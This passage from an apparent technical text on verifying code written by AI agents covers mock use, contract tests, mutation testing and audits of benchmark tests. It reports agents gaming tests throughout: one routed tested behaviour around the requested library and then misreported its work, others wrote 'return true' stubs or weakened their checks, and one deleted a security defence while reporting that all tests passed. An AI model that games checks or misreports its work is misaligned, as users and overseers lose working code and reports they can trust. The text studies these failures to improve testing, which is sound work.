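The second question, whether the requested part is the part that runs, comes from an experiment at Microsoft. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table, a component that shows rows a user can sort, select and resize. The original was written for the web framework React, and its source code served as the specification. The agents had to reproduce it for another framework, Angular, as a reusable library that other programmers could build into their own pages. The task description asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and explicitly ruled out one big demo.

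The researchers ran 222 tests that clicked and typed in a real browser and compared the result with the original's behaviour. A browser can't open a library, only a page that uses it, so the tests ran against a demo page. They could run on any page with the right addresses and didn't check that the page used the library.

The agent was GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each model did three runs in each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agents didn't have the tests. In the second, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result but not its code, and they were told to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the researchers removed that warning and loosened some other instructions. They then checked whether each delivered page used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing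 and keyboard navigation.

| Access to the tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs where the page bypassed the library for at least one feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 148–189 | 0 of 6 |
| Yes, with the warning | 161–222 | 2 of 6 |
| Yes, without the warning | 221–222 | 5 of 6 |

In the seven affected runs, the agent had put the tested behaviour directly into the demo page. The library sometimes contained a working version of the feature that the page never called, and sometimes lacked the feature. One GPT-5.5 agent wrote no library, just a single 1,758-line file that passed 221 tests, but its closing message said it had built reusable table parts with sorting, selection and resizing. Another GPT-5.5 agent had noted early on that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe."

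Claude bypassed the library in two of its six runs with access to the tests, both without the warning, and GPT-5.5 did so in five of six. In its sixth run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests and produced a connected but incomplete library that passed 161 of them. Claude left out things the tests didn't check, even when its pages used the library properly. Each of its three libraries from the first condition included the file needed to publish it and 10 or 11 files of unit tests, but none of its six deliveries from the other conditions included either.

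The first row of the table is weaker evidence than the other two. Those libraries had no demo page that the browser tests could use. The researchers wrote the pages themselves and made them call the library, so the zero doesn't show that the agents would have done the same. One of the six libraries also had no arrow-key navigation of its own.

Ma and colleagues present their result as proof that this failure exists, and leave open how common it is. Their 18 runs, three per model and condition, used only one task and one tool, so they can't show more than that. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is especially uncertain because they differed in several ways. Newer models may also do better. But the same conditions arise whenever someone asks for a reusable component and tests it only through a page that the agent wrote.

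Agents still need access to the browser tests. Without them, the agents missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours, because they relied on unit tests that didn't cover what happens when a user clicks and drags. With the browser tests, they got nearly all the behaviour right but often in the wrong place, so the user needs another check on where the behaviour comes from.

### Disabling a component and rerunning its tests

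Ma and colleagues used such a check to confirm their reading of the code. They replaced the body of a library method with code that does nothing, kept its name and arguments so the program would still build, and reran the tests for that feature.

Two deliveries had passed all 222 tests, including the 29 for resizing columns. In Claude's delivery, disabling the library's resize method made 12 of the 29 fail. In GPT-5.5's delivery, all 29 still passed, because the page resized the columns with its own code and never called the library. The researchers repeated this for all 12 features that they had identified by reading as present in the library but unused, and the number of passing tests never changed. They also disabled three features that the pages did use, and tests failed each time.

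For the bill splitter, one would replace the body of `split` with `return []` and rerun the payment page's tests. If they all pass, either the page calculates the shares elsewhere or its tests don't check the shares. Making `split` raise an error instead distinguishes these cases. If the tests still pass, they almost certainly never reach `split` (unless the page catches the error and continues). If they now fail, the page calls `split` but no test checks what it returns.

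The check takes little time because it needs only one test run for each component. In one recorded run, all 222 browser tests took 52 seconds. An agent can do the check, preferably not the one that wrote the code. The check suits every component that the request names, such as a library, a payment module or a new search algorithm. If a component runs only in an emergency, as a backup server does, the test has to create the emergency first.

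A failure shows only that the tests depend on the component, and they may still test it poorly. In Claude's delivery, 17 of the 29 resize tests passed even though columns could no longer be resized. Those 17 may well check other things, such as whether the resize handle appears, but a team that counted all 29 as tests of resizing would overestimate its protection.

### Testing through the interface that users call

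An integration test should use the software the way its users do. Ma and colleagues give the usual cases: open a web page in a browser, send requests to a web service, and run a command-line program from the command line. In their experiment, the agents without the browser tests never opened a web page in a browser. One considered a browser test but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic." Its library later failed 33 of the 222 tests.

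Programmers import a library, and other people use the interfaces those programmers build with it. Tests that cover only the interface can pass even when the library is missing. Whoever writes the tests can prevent this by also writing the demo page and having it import the library by name. The tests then fail immediately if an agent leaves the library empty.

The researchers had to do something like this for the six libraries without a suitable page. Each library took between 1,240 and 3,392 lines of code, partly because every agent had chosen its own names and structure for features such as sorting. A team can avoid most of that work by setting the names in the specification. If the team states in its request for the bill splitter that other programs will call `billing.split(total, n)`, one small test program can check any agent's version.

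The test should also read the result where the user would find it. For a payment, that means checking the amounts on the guest's receipt and in the restaurant's account, rather than an internal variable. Such tests are slower than unit tests, and their failures are harder to trace to a particular part. A project therefore needs many unit tests to locate faults and a smaller number of tests through the real interface to show that the parts work together.

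### What mocks are good for

Mocks, the stand-ins with fixed replies, are the most common reason why an integration test integrates less than its name suggests. They do have good uses. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, give the example of a program that charges a card and tries again, up to three times in all, if the bank doesn't answer. A real bank won't time out on request, but a mock will. In Python, a version of their test looks like this:

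```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def test_one_timeout():
    bank = Mock()
    bank.authorize.side_effect = [TimeoutError, True, True]
    assert charge(bank, 3400)
    assert bank.authorize.call_count == 2
```

The mock times out on the first call and approves the payment on later ones. A faulty version of `charge` does not stop after the approval and calls the bank a third time. It still returns the right answer, so the first assertion passes. Only the second assertion, which counts the calls, catches a fault that could charge the guest twice.

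A mock behaves the way its author believes the real service does. If the agent wrongly believes that the bank takes amounts in dollars, it will probably write both the program and the mock that way, so the test will pass despite the mistake. The round-trip tests from an earlier section have the same weakness. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that replacing every part with a mock gives no real insight into how the parts fit together.

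Weber and colleagues ran into this with their grading application, which used a language model to suggest grades. Four features passed the whole test suite and then failed in use:

- A preview of a document appeared as a security error, because real browsers block that way of displaying it.
- A feature that generates text produced nothing, because a length limit had cut off the language model's reply. The mock's reply was never too long.
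- A feature that overwrites existing data destroyed it when the language model returned an empty reply.
- An image of a plot was too large for the real service to accept.

All four faults were in places where the tests had used a mock or a simplified browser instead of the real component. The first installation on a server then exposed four more problems, including a secret that the set-up had garbled. This is one developer's experience with one application, but none of the faults is unusual. A few tests with the real browser and language model would have had a fair chance of finding them.

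### Whether agents use too many mocks

Agents seem to use mocks somewhat more often than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to a project's code) from 2025, in 2,168 projects that had files for coding agents. Agents added a mock in 36% of their commits that touched tests, compared with 26% for other commits.

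That comparison could mislead if agents happen to work in projects that need more mocks. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. Across 114,134 Java pull requests, 60.1% of those with agent involvement changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the others. Within a typical project, however, the predicted rates were 55.0% with agents and 45.8% without. The overall rates were close because agents did more of their work in projects where people changed tests less often.

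Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors within the same projects. In the 179 projects where agents were most active, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else. In 282 projects with less agent activity, the shares were 27% and 24%, a difference the researchers call negligible. These figures are more trustworthy than the overall ones, and they suggest that agents are modestly more likely to add mocks.

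The study can't show whether the extra mocks did any harm. It identified mocks by names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", which doesn't separate harmful mocks from useful ones, and a mock of a payment service may be useful. Some commits not attributed to an agent may also contain AI-written code.

The accuracy of the mocks is a separate matter. Ning and colleagues removed the mocks from 165 test suites for real Java and Python projects and had models and agents write new mocks. When DeepSeek V4 Pro worked alone, 44% of the Java tests ran and passed. When it worked inside a coding agent that could run the tests and make corrections, 71% to 89% did, depending on which of three agents was used.

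The agents' mocks weren't consistently more faithful, though. The researchers compared the replies programmed into each mock with those in a reference version, using a score that falls for both wrong and missing replies. On the Python projects, the model alone scored 64% and the agents about 50%. The agents did better in Java, at 61% to 76%. An agent that runs the tests learns whether a mock makes them pass, but not how the real service behaves.

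The researchers deliberately made the experiment hard by removing the real components' code and giving each agent only five minutes. A reply can also differ from the reference and still be realistic. But agents often write mocks for outside services whose code they can't see, so the result is a good reason to check model-written mocks against something real.

Some projects tell their agents not to use mocks. The instructions for browser-use, a tool that lets models operate a browser, read "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which didn't seem to fall under the exception. One project without a comparison doesn't prove that the instruction worked, but adding it takes only one line. In October 2025, about 102,000 of the 112,000 instruction files for Claude on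 GitHub mentioned tests, but only 13,000 mentioned mocks.

Integration tests should by default use the real version of anything the team owns and can easily run, including its own functions and a test database. A total ban on mocks is too strict for most software, and mocks are appropriate for services that cost money, can do damage or must be made to fail on command. An agent should have to give a reason for mocking anything else.

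### Contract tests

When a test does need a stand-in, a *contract test* can check that the stand-in behaves like the real service. It runs the same checks on both:

```python
import pytest

@pytest.fixture(params=[FakeBank, PracticeBank])
def bank(request):
    return request.param()

def test_repeated_payment_counts_once(bank):
    order = bank.new_order()
    bank.pay(order, 3400)
    bank.pay(order, 3400)
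    assert bank.charges(order) == [3400]
```

`FakeBank` is the team's own imitation of the bank's service. `PracticeBank` connects to the practice system that many payment companies offer, where no real money moves. The test runs once with each. If it fails only with `FakeBank`, the imitation needs repair. If it fails only with `PracticeBank`, the team has misunderstood the service or the service has changed. The expected result should therefore come from the bank's documentation, not from the output of `FakeBank`.

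Once both pass, the team is somewhat justified in using the fast imitation in its other tests. But as Hora and Robbes note, mocks can stop matching the real code as it changes, and the tests that rely on them will keep passing. The contract tests therefore need to run regularly against the real service, perhaps every night, while the agent uses the imitation during the day.

A contract test covers only the behaviour it checks, so the test above wouldn't reveal that the real bank rejects payments under 50 cents. Failures in real use, such as the empty replies and oversized images in the grading application, are a good source of further checks. Each can become a contract test and a behaviour that the imitation reproduces.

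### Copies of outside services

Until recently, few teams would have paid for an imitation much richer than `FakeBank`, but coding agents have made larger ones affordable. The best-known example is from the software company StrongDM, where a small team has used agents to build software since July 2025 under the rule that people neither write nor review the code. McCarthy (2026) recounts in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the agents soon took shortcuts such as `return true` to pass narrow tests. The team moved to scenarios that play through a user's whole task, and it often keeps these scenarios outside the codebase.

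According to *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), the team's product managed users' permissions across several connected services. Testing it with the real services would mean creating and removing thousands of accounts at other companies, which limit how many requests a customer may send. So the team built working copies of six services to run the scenarios against: the login service Okta, the project tracker Jira, the chat service Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets.

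Unlike a mock, a copy of this kind keeps state. A mock of Slack might return "message sent" for every request. A copy stores the message, shows it to the channel's members and refuses anyone who isn't a member. It can therefore expose feature isolation in the product, for example when the code that removes a user's access works but a later step restores that access.

As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent the full public documentation of a service's programming interface and had it build a copy of the service as a single self-contained program. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, later added that the team kept them accurate by requiring each one to be fully compatible with the popular, publicly available client libraries that other programmers use to connect to the service. These libraries are a clever choice of oracle because the people who wrote them had never seen the agent's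 code, so they are unlikely to have made the same mistakes.

StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes how the team also tested each copy against the live service until it found no more differences in behaviour, which is a contract test on a large scale. With these copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without charges or blocked accounts, repeat each one under identical conditions, and try failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the real service.

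The evidence that this works comes mostly from StrongDM, although Willison saw a demonstration in October 2025. The company's descriptions don't give figures for how closely the copies match the originals or how many faults the copies have caught or missed. The team stopped finding differences, but that also depends on how hard it looked. A client library can reveal that a reply has the wrong format, but probably not that the copy lets the wrong person open a document, which matters a great deal in software that manages permissions.

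Cost is another obstacle. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on language models has room for improvement. Willison estimates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the approach far less interesting at that price. But most teams don't need to copy six complete services. A restaurant's program may use only five or six of its bank's functions, and an agent can copy those, with a contract test for each, at a small fraction of the cost.

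## Measuring whether a test suite would catch a wrong program

A team that has written unit tests, integration tests and contract tests still doesn't know what fraction of wrong programs would pass all of them, which is the false-pass rate f in the formula from the second section. The team can estimate f by running the suite on programs it knows are wrong. Many teams instead measure line coverage, which takes a single run of the suite but only shows which lines the tests execute, not whether they would catch a mistake in those lines.

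### Why line coverage is a weak measure

Line coverage records which lines ran, but not whether a wrong result would have made a test fail. This test runs every line of the one-line `split` that drops the leftover cents:

```python
def test_split_runs():
    split(100, 3)
```

The test has no assertion, so it fails only if the function raises an error. *Branch coverage* is stricter and measures whether each decision in the code has gone both ways. But the one-line `split` makes no decisions, so the test gets full branch coverage too.

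Model-written suites often reach full coverage. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026), ten model configurations wrote suites for 100 Python classes, using four prompts. Among the suites that ran, median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt. The average share of planted faults they caught ranged from 84% to 96%. This share had a correlation of only 0.11 with line coverage, partly because coverage was so close to 100% that it hardly varied. Suites with more tests tended to catch a slightly smaller share of the faults.

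Coverage is also a poor target for an agent that writes tests. In *Test vs Mutant*, Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model different kinds of feedback on its tests for code involved in 50 real Java bugs. The finished tests detected 34% of the bugs when the feedback listed the lines that no test had run, and 54% when it described planted faults that the tests had missed.

### Mutation testing on the bill splitter

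Mutation testing plants such faults systematically. Here is a version of `split` that divides every valid bill correctly:

```python
def split(total, n):
    q, r = divmod(total, n)
    return [q + 1] * r + [q] * (n - r)
```

`divmod` returns the quotient and the remainder, so the first r people pay q + 1 cents and the others pay q.

A mutation tool first runs the suite on this code, where every test has to pass. It then makes a mutant, a copy with one small fault, and runs the suite again. If any test fails, the suite has *killed* the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant *survives*. The tool repeats this for each mutant, and the mutation score is the share that the suite kills. These are the results of five mutants, with wrong results in bold:

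| Change to the code | `split(100, 2)` | `split(90, 3)` | `split(100, 3)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [50, 50] | [30, 30, 30] | [34, 33, 33] |
| `q + 1` becomes `q` | [50, 50] | [30, 30, 30] | **[33, 33, 33]** |
| `q + 1` becomes `q + 2` | [50, 50] | [30, 30, 30] | **[35, 33, 33]** |
| The two parts swap places | [50, 50] | [30, 30, 30] | **[33, 33, 34]** |
| `n - r` becomes `n + r` | [50, 50] | [30, 30, 30] | **[34, 33, 33, 33, 33]** |
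| The divisor becomes `n + 1` | **[34, 33]** | **[23, 23, 22]** | **[25, 25, 25]** |

The two tests from the first section cover every line but kill only the last mutant, for a score of 20%. Both bills divide evenly, so r is zero, the list of larger shares is empty, and subtracting r gives the same result as adding it. Adding the test `split(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]` raises the score to 100%.

The list of survivors is more useful than the score, because each survivor is a specific wrong program that the suite accepts. The first mutant, for example, behaves exactly like the faulty program from the first section. A mutant can survive because no test runs the altered line, in which case the suite needs a test that reaches it. It can also survive because the tests run the line without exposing the difference, which calls for a stronger assertion or a better input. *Can Coding Agents Write and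 Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) counts these two cases separately.

Models can write tests that kill surviving mutants. The original tests in *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks in large software systems, killed 61% of 1,688 mutants. After two coding agents added tests for the surviving mutants, the combined suites killed 96%. Each new test had to check an outcome specified in the written proposal for the change, and the researchers rejected tests that depended on internal names. Without these rules, a test could kill a mutant by rejecting every program that differs from the reference solution, including correct ones.

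Surviving mutants can also be a sign of unnecessary code. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), the held-out tests of SWE-bench Verified killed 83% of mutants in the parts of agents' patches that those tests needed, but only 31% in the other parts. Some gap is inevitable, since the tests determined which parts counted as needed. Still, when many mutants survive in one function, it's worth asking, before anyone writes tests for it, whether the agent should delete it.

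Mutation testing can also reveal that an agent has weakened its tests to get them to run. Ning and colleagues compared the mutants killed by model-written Java tests with those killed by the reference tests. The similarity was 91% for GPT-5.5 working alone and 60% to 71% for coding agents that could run and repair their tests. The agents had sometimes relaxed or dropped checks, such as one on how often the program calls a service. The agents all used a DeepSeek model, which may account for some of the difference.

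### Equivalent mutants and running time

Some mutants survive because they aren't wrong. Suppose `split` had a shortcut for bills that divide evenly:

```python
if r == 0:
    return [q] * n
```

Changing `==` to `<=` makes no difference, because a remainder is never negative when n is positive. No test can kill this *equivalent mutant*. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) therefore defines the mutation score as the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill. But no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so someone has to judge which surviving mutants are equivalent. Studies have put the share of equivalent mutants at 5% to 20%. A team shouldn't demand a score of 100% from an agent, because if an equivalent mutant is still counted, the agent could reach that score only by changing the code or by testing how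 it works internally.

The other drawback is time. If a program has 2,000 mutants and its suite takes a minute, a full run takes 33 hours. Tools can shorten this by running only the tests that reach the altered line and stopping at the first failure. Mutating only the lines that a change touches also helps. Mutants can run in parallel, but *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns that they interfere with one another on a shared branch, so each needs its own copy of the code.

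In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, without running any code, whether a new test would work, add coverage and kill more mutants. Its F1 score averaged 0.69, where 1 is perfect. That may be good enough to choose which tests to try first, but the tests still have to be run.

### When the scores track real bugs

Planted faults stand in for real ones, so a mutation score is useful only if suites with higher scores also find more real bugs. Two earlier studies, mainly of human-written tests, cast doubt on this by finding that coverage and mutation scores had little relation to fault detection among suites of the same size.

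Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated this work with 101,123 tests written by 11 models, in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* Each model wrote tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug, working from the fixed version and, separately, from the buggy one. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

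Branch coverage and mutation score both distinguished better models from worse ones when the tests were written from the fixed version. Across 13 model settings (some models ran both with and without extended reasoning), each measure had a correlation of about 0.86 with the share of bugs detected. This doesn't contradict the results of Al-Ahmad and colleagues if coverage of these Java methods wasn't already close to 100% for every model.

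Within a single model, the correlations were weak. The scores can therefore help a team choose a model to write its tests, but once it has chosen one, a rise in score from 80% to 85% is poor evidence that a suite will find more real bugs. The weak result isn't conclusive, because each data point averaged the suites for 100 randomly chosen methods, and such averages probably differ too little to show much of a relationship.

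For tests written from the buggy code, coverage had little relation to bug detection in any of the comparisons. Mutation testing doesn't work in this case because it requires a suite that passes on the existing code. A test that exposes the existing bug fails on that code, so it must be removed before mutation testing can start.

For example, suppose the suite for the one-line `split` includes the earlier test that expects [33, 33, 33] for a bill of 100 cents. A mutant that replaces `//` with `/` fails that test, and one that replaces `* n` with `* (n + 1)` fails every test. The suite gets a perfect score on these mutants even though it requires the buggy output, and the team would have to remove the correct test, which expects [34, 33, 33].

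A mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes to a program's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. An agent's code is new and may well be wrong, so the team should first decide what the correct results are, then use mutants to look for gaps in the tests.

### Mutants that a model writes to pass the tests

Rule-based tools make simple changes, such as turning a plus into a minus, and most of the resulting mutants are easy to catch. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) instead gave a model a short Python function, its description and its existing tests, and asked for a subtly wrong version that would pass all of those tests. They then checked whether the new version was wrong by running a much larger set of tests that the model never saw.

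The functions came from HumanEval and MBPP, the two benchmarks of short problems from the second section. The table gives the share of mutants that passed the existing tests and failed the larger set:

| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| The rule-based tool mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |

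Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of five models. The weakest, GPT 4.1 Mini, scored 32% and 39% with the tests. Mutmut produced each mutant faster but took longer to find a useful one. On HumanEval, it needed 54 seconds per verified fault, compared with 37 for GPT 5.1 Codex Mini, although the model's output also costs money.

Sixty-five of Gemini's mutants passed even the larger test sets. One of the researchers read them all and judged that 49 were real faults, nine were equivalent mutants, and seven depended on an unclear description. One real fault, in a function that counts how often one string occurs in another, was missed because even the larger set never tried an empty string. One unclear description, for a function that merges three dictionaries, didn't specify which value to keep when two of them share a key.

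The existing suites had only about eight tests per HumanEval function and three per MBPP function, so success rates against a thorough suite would presumably be lower. But the request closely resembles test gaming, and the results suggest how easily a model that can read a small suite can write a wrong program that passes it. A team can use a model this way to find gaps in its tests before an agent exploits them. Every successful mutant gives the wrong answer for some input, and the team can add a test that pairs that input with the right answer from the specification.

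### Mutation-guided tests at Meta

Meta uses mutants to generate tests for its apps. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, ACH, which starts from a concern in plain words, such as a past privacy fault. A model rewrites code so that it contains a similar fault. If the existing tests catch the fault, ACH discards the mutant. Otherwise the model judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original and, if it does, writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Engineers review only the test, so they don't spend time on equivalent mutants.

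In late 2024, ACH processed 10,795 classes (units of code) and produced 571 tests, each of which caught a fault that no existing test caught. Of these tests, 277 added no line coverage, so keeping only tests that raise coverage would have discarded almost half. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, was weak by current standards. More than a third of the 381 mutants researchers checked by hand were equivalent to the original code, often because the model had only added a comment marking a bug.

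*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that looks for bugs in proposed changes. For each risky change, a model infers the change's purpose from its title, summary and code, and lists ways it might go wrong. It turns each risk into a mutant of the old code and writes tests that pass on the old code but fail on the mutant. The system then runs these tests on the new code.

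A test that fails after a change may reveal a bug, or the change may have altered the behaviour on purpose. After automatic filters removed many of the false alarms, the researchers consulted engineers on 41 failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production. Only about one failure in five was a real bug, but the checks were worthwhile because engineers could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes. The approach should also suit changes by coding agents, as long as the old version works and the tests are based on it rather than on the agent's new code.

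### Trial runs before the agent starts

Mutation testing requires a correct program to alter, which usually doesn't exist before an agent has built a new feature. A team can still run the suite on a few obviously wrong programs.

The easiest wrong program to make is a stub, a function with the right name and arguments that does nothing. Running the tests against a stub is the disable-and-rerun check from the previous section, applied before there is any code to disable. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* calls a test vacuous if it passes on both the real code and the stub. Some vacuous tests are legitimate. For example, a test that checks that no card number appears in a log passes on a program that logs nothing, so it needs a second test that checks that the log records the payment.

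Designers of benchmarks for agents run similar checks. In *Anchor* (2026), a benchmark based on the business software Odoo, a run that did nothing failed all 300 tasks, and the reference solution passed all of them. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) adds a run that reports the required outputs without making the required changes. For the restaurant, that would be a payment page that displays "paid" but stores no payment.

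Almost any test suite catches a stub, so a plausible wrong program is a better check of the suite. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) avoids empty patches and syntax errors because they don't resemble realistic agent mistakes. It accepts a task only if the new tests pass on a reference solution and at least one fails on a plausible faulty version for the intended reason. When the task is to fix a bug, the code before the fix already serves as the faulty version. But a test that fails on that code only because of a misspelled import hasn't detected the bug.

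Another trial program is a lookup table, which a short script can build from the inputs and expected results in the visible tests. If the table passes most of the held-out tests, the held-out tests mostly repeat the visible examples and add little.

The last trial takes more computing time but needs no expected results. The team has an agent write the program several times in separate sessions, keeps the versions that pass the suite, and runs them all on a few thousand generated inputs. Two passing versions of `split` might return [35, 33, 33] and [34, 34, 33] for a bill of 101 cents. Unless the specification allows both, at least one version is wrong and the suite failed to catch it. *Probe to Generate* (2026) uses similar evidence to find weak spots in benchmarks, treating each plausible wrong repair that passes the tests as a sign of behaviour that the tests don't check. Agreement between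 versions is weaker evidence than disagreement, because several runs of one model may share a mistake.

Here is how three suites for `split` do on four such programs:

| Program | The first two tests | Plus `split(100, 3)` | Plus the property-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | caught | caught | caught |
| Drops the leftover cents | passes | caught | caught |
| Looks up the answers to the example tests | passes | passes | caught |
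| Gives all leftover cents to the first person | passes | passes | caught |
| *Mutation score on the five mutants* | *20%* | *100%* | *100%* |

The second suite has a perfect mutation score but accepts two of the four wrong programs. Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests which catch small faults will also catch larger ones. This often holds for slips in otherwise sound code, but a lookup table or a different rule for the leftover cents isn't a slip in the correct program. So even when no mutants survive, f may still be above zero for the programs an agent might write.

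A suite should also accept correct programs that look different from the reference. *SWE-ABS* (2026) counts rejecting a correct alternative as a weakness of the suite, just like accepting a wrong program. At least one trial program should therefore be a correct, independently written one.

### Requirements that no mutant breaks

In the mutation example, the original `split` function returns an empty list when asked to divide a bill among minus two people, although the specification requires it to refuse. The suite can miss this fault and still kill all five mutants, because a mutation tool can only alter existing code, and this function has no line that checks the number of people.

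One remedy is to build mutants from the specification. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), each mutant breaks one specified behaviour and should affect the others as little as possible. For the bill splitter, someone would first write a version that refuses invalid input, then change it to make one mutant that accepts zero people, another that accepts a negative number, and so on for each rule.

In Sion and April's experiment, the builder's own tests had a median mutation score of 95% but missed about 15% of the faults the researchers planted. The missed faults included the payment identifier tied to a login session, a mistake the builder's own code had avoided.

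No mutant can represent a requirement that nobody wrote down. In the same experiment, the specification for a document storage service allowed users to read only their own documents but left open whether an administrator may read everyone's. Verifiers that worked from the specification raised other open questions, such as whether an empty payment identifier is valid, but none raised this one. A test suite for this service could kill every mutant whether or not the program lets administrators read everyone's documents, and only the people responsible for the service can decide which behavior is wrong.

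## What agents do with tests that are wrong or too strict

Test suites also reject correct programs. A programmer who runs into such a *false failure* may suspect the test and ask whoever wrote it. An agent that is trying to get every test to pass may instead change a correct program until it fits the faulty test. Suppose someone mistypes an expected value for `split`:

```python
def test_uneven_bill():
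    assert split(100, 3) == [33, 33, 34]
```

A correct `split` returns [34, 33, 33] and fails because the test wrongly expects the larger share last. The agent can pass by treating this bill as a special case, which makes the program wrong for that bill only. It can also put the larger shares last on every bill, which looks tidier but gives a wrong answer whenever a bill doesn't divide evenly. Either way, the suite passes, so nobody has a reason to look at the test again.

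Following a wrong test can make code less secure. In an example from *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), the task required an agent to preserve a defence against session fixation, an attack that hijacks a user's login, but a corrupted test contradicted this requirement. The agent deleted the line that provided the defence and reported that all tests passed.

A test can also turn an accident of measurement into a requirement. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes two applications that agents rebuilt from existing ones. In both, the tests recorded how someone had measured the old program instead of what it should do, and the agents built that measurement quirk into the new program.

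### Three kinds of faulty test

The mistyped test has a wrong expected value, and real projects contain such tests too. In the open-source project flipt, the "is not one of" operator once behaved exactly like "is one of", and the tests checked for this wrong behavior. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit from February 2026, those tests ended up in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent that implements the operator correctly fails the task.

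Tests can also contradict each other. If one test expects [34, 33, 33] for a bill of 100 cents and another expects [33, 33, 34], no program can pass both without special-casing the tests. This can happen when a rule changes and someone updates only one of the tests.

Finally, a test can require details that the specification leaves open, such as the exact text of a message, the name of an internal function or the order in which a program calls its parts. This test is too strict:

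```python
def test_refuses_zero_people():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="^n must be positive$"):
        split(100, 0)
```

Over-strict tests are a bigger problem in held-out suites. For example, a test that requires an error message's exact wording will fail a function that is just as correct but refuses with the message "need at least one person". An agent that can see the test will copy the required wording, which does little harm beyond making the message harder to improve later. If the test is held out, the agent can't know the wording, and its correct program fails.

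### Audits of benchmark tests

The best counts of faulty tests come from coding benchmarks, many of which take their tests from real projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems they reviewed, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

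In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details. In one problem, the task was to make the code checker pylint show type hints in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution that used another name would fail before any check ran. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

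OpenAI also found that some of the solutions were in the models' training data. This made the strict tests misleading in a second way, because a held-out test of an unstated detail can reward memory over skill. For example, one Django task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that such a parameter existed.

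OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, in which the most common problem was tests that check too little. One task requires that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks itself and withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents working with a researcher judged 200 of those broken (27% of the public tasks), and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34%).

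Tests that accept wrong patches inflate scores. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted, all from the 30 top-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 19.8% of them, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One original test for Django used only passwords that were already text, so it accepted 25 patches that left out a necessary conversion. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, since stronger tests can also be too strict.

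VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by Datacurve in which a language model judged patches from ten model configurations on 30 tasks. SWE-Bench Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. For another benchmark, DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%.

These rates show how much a failure tells an agent about its code. As before, let p be the chance that a program is correct, c the chance that a correct program passes, and f the chance that a wrong one does. Then:

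P(correct given fail) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

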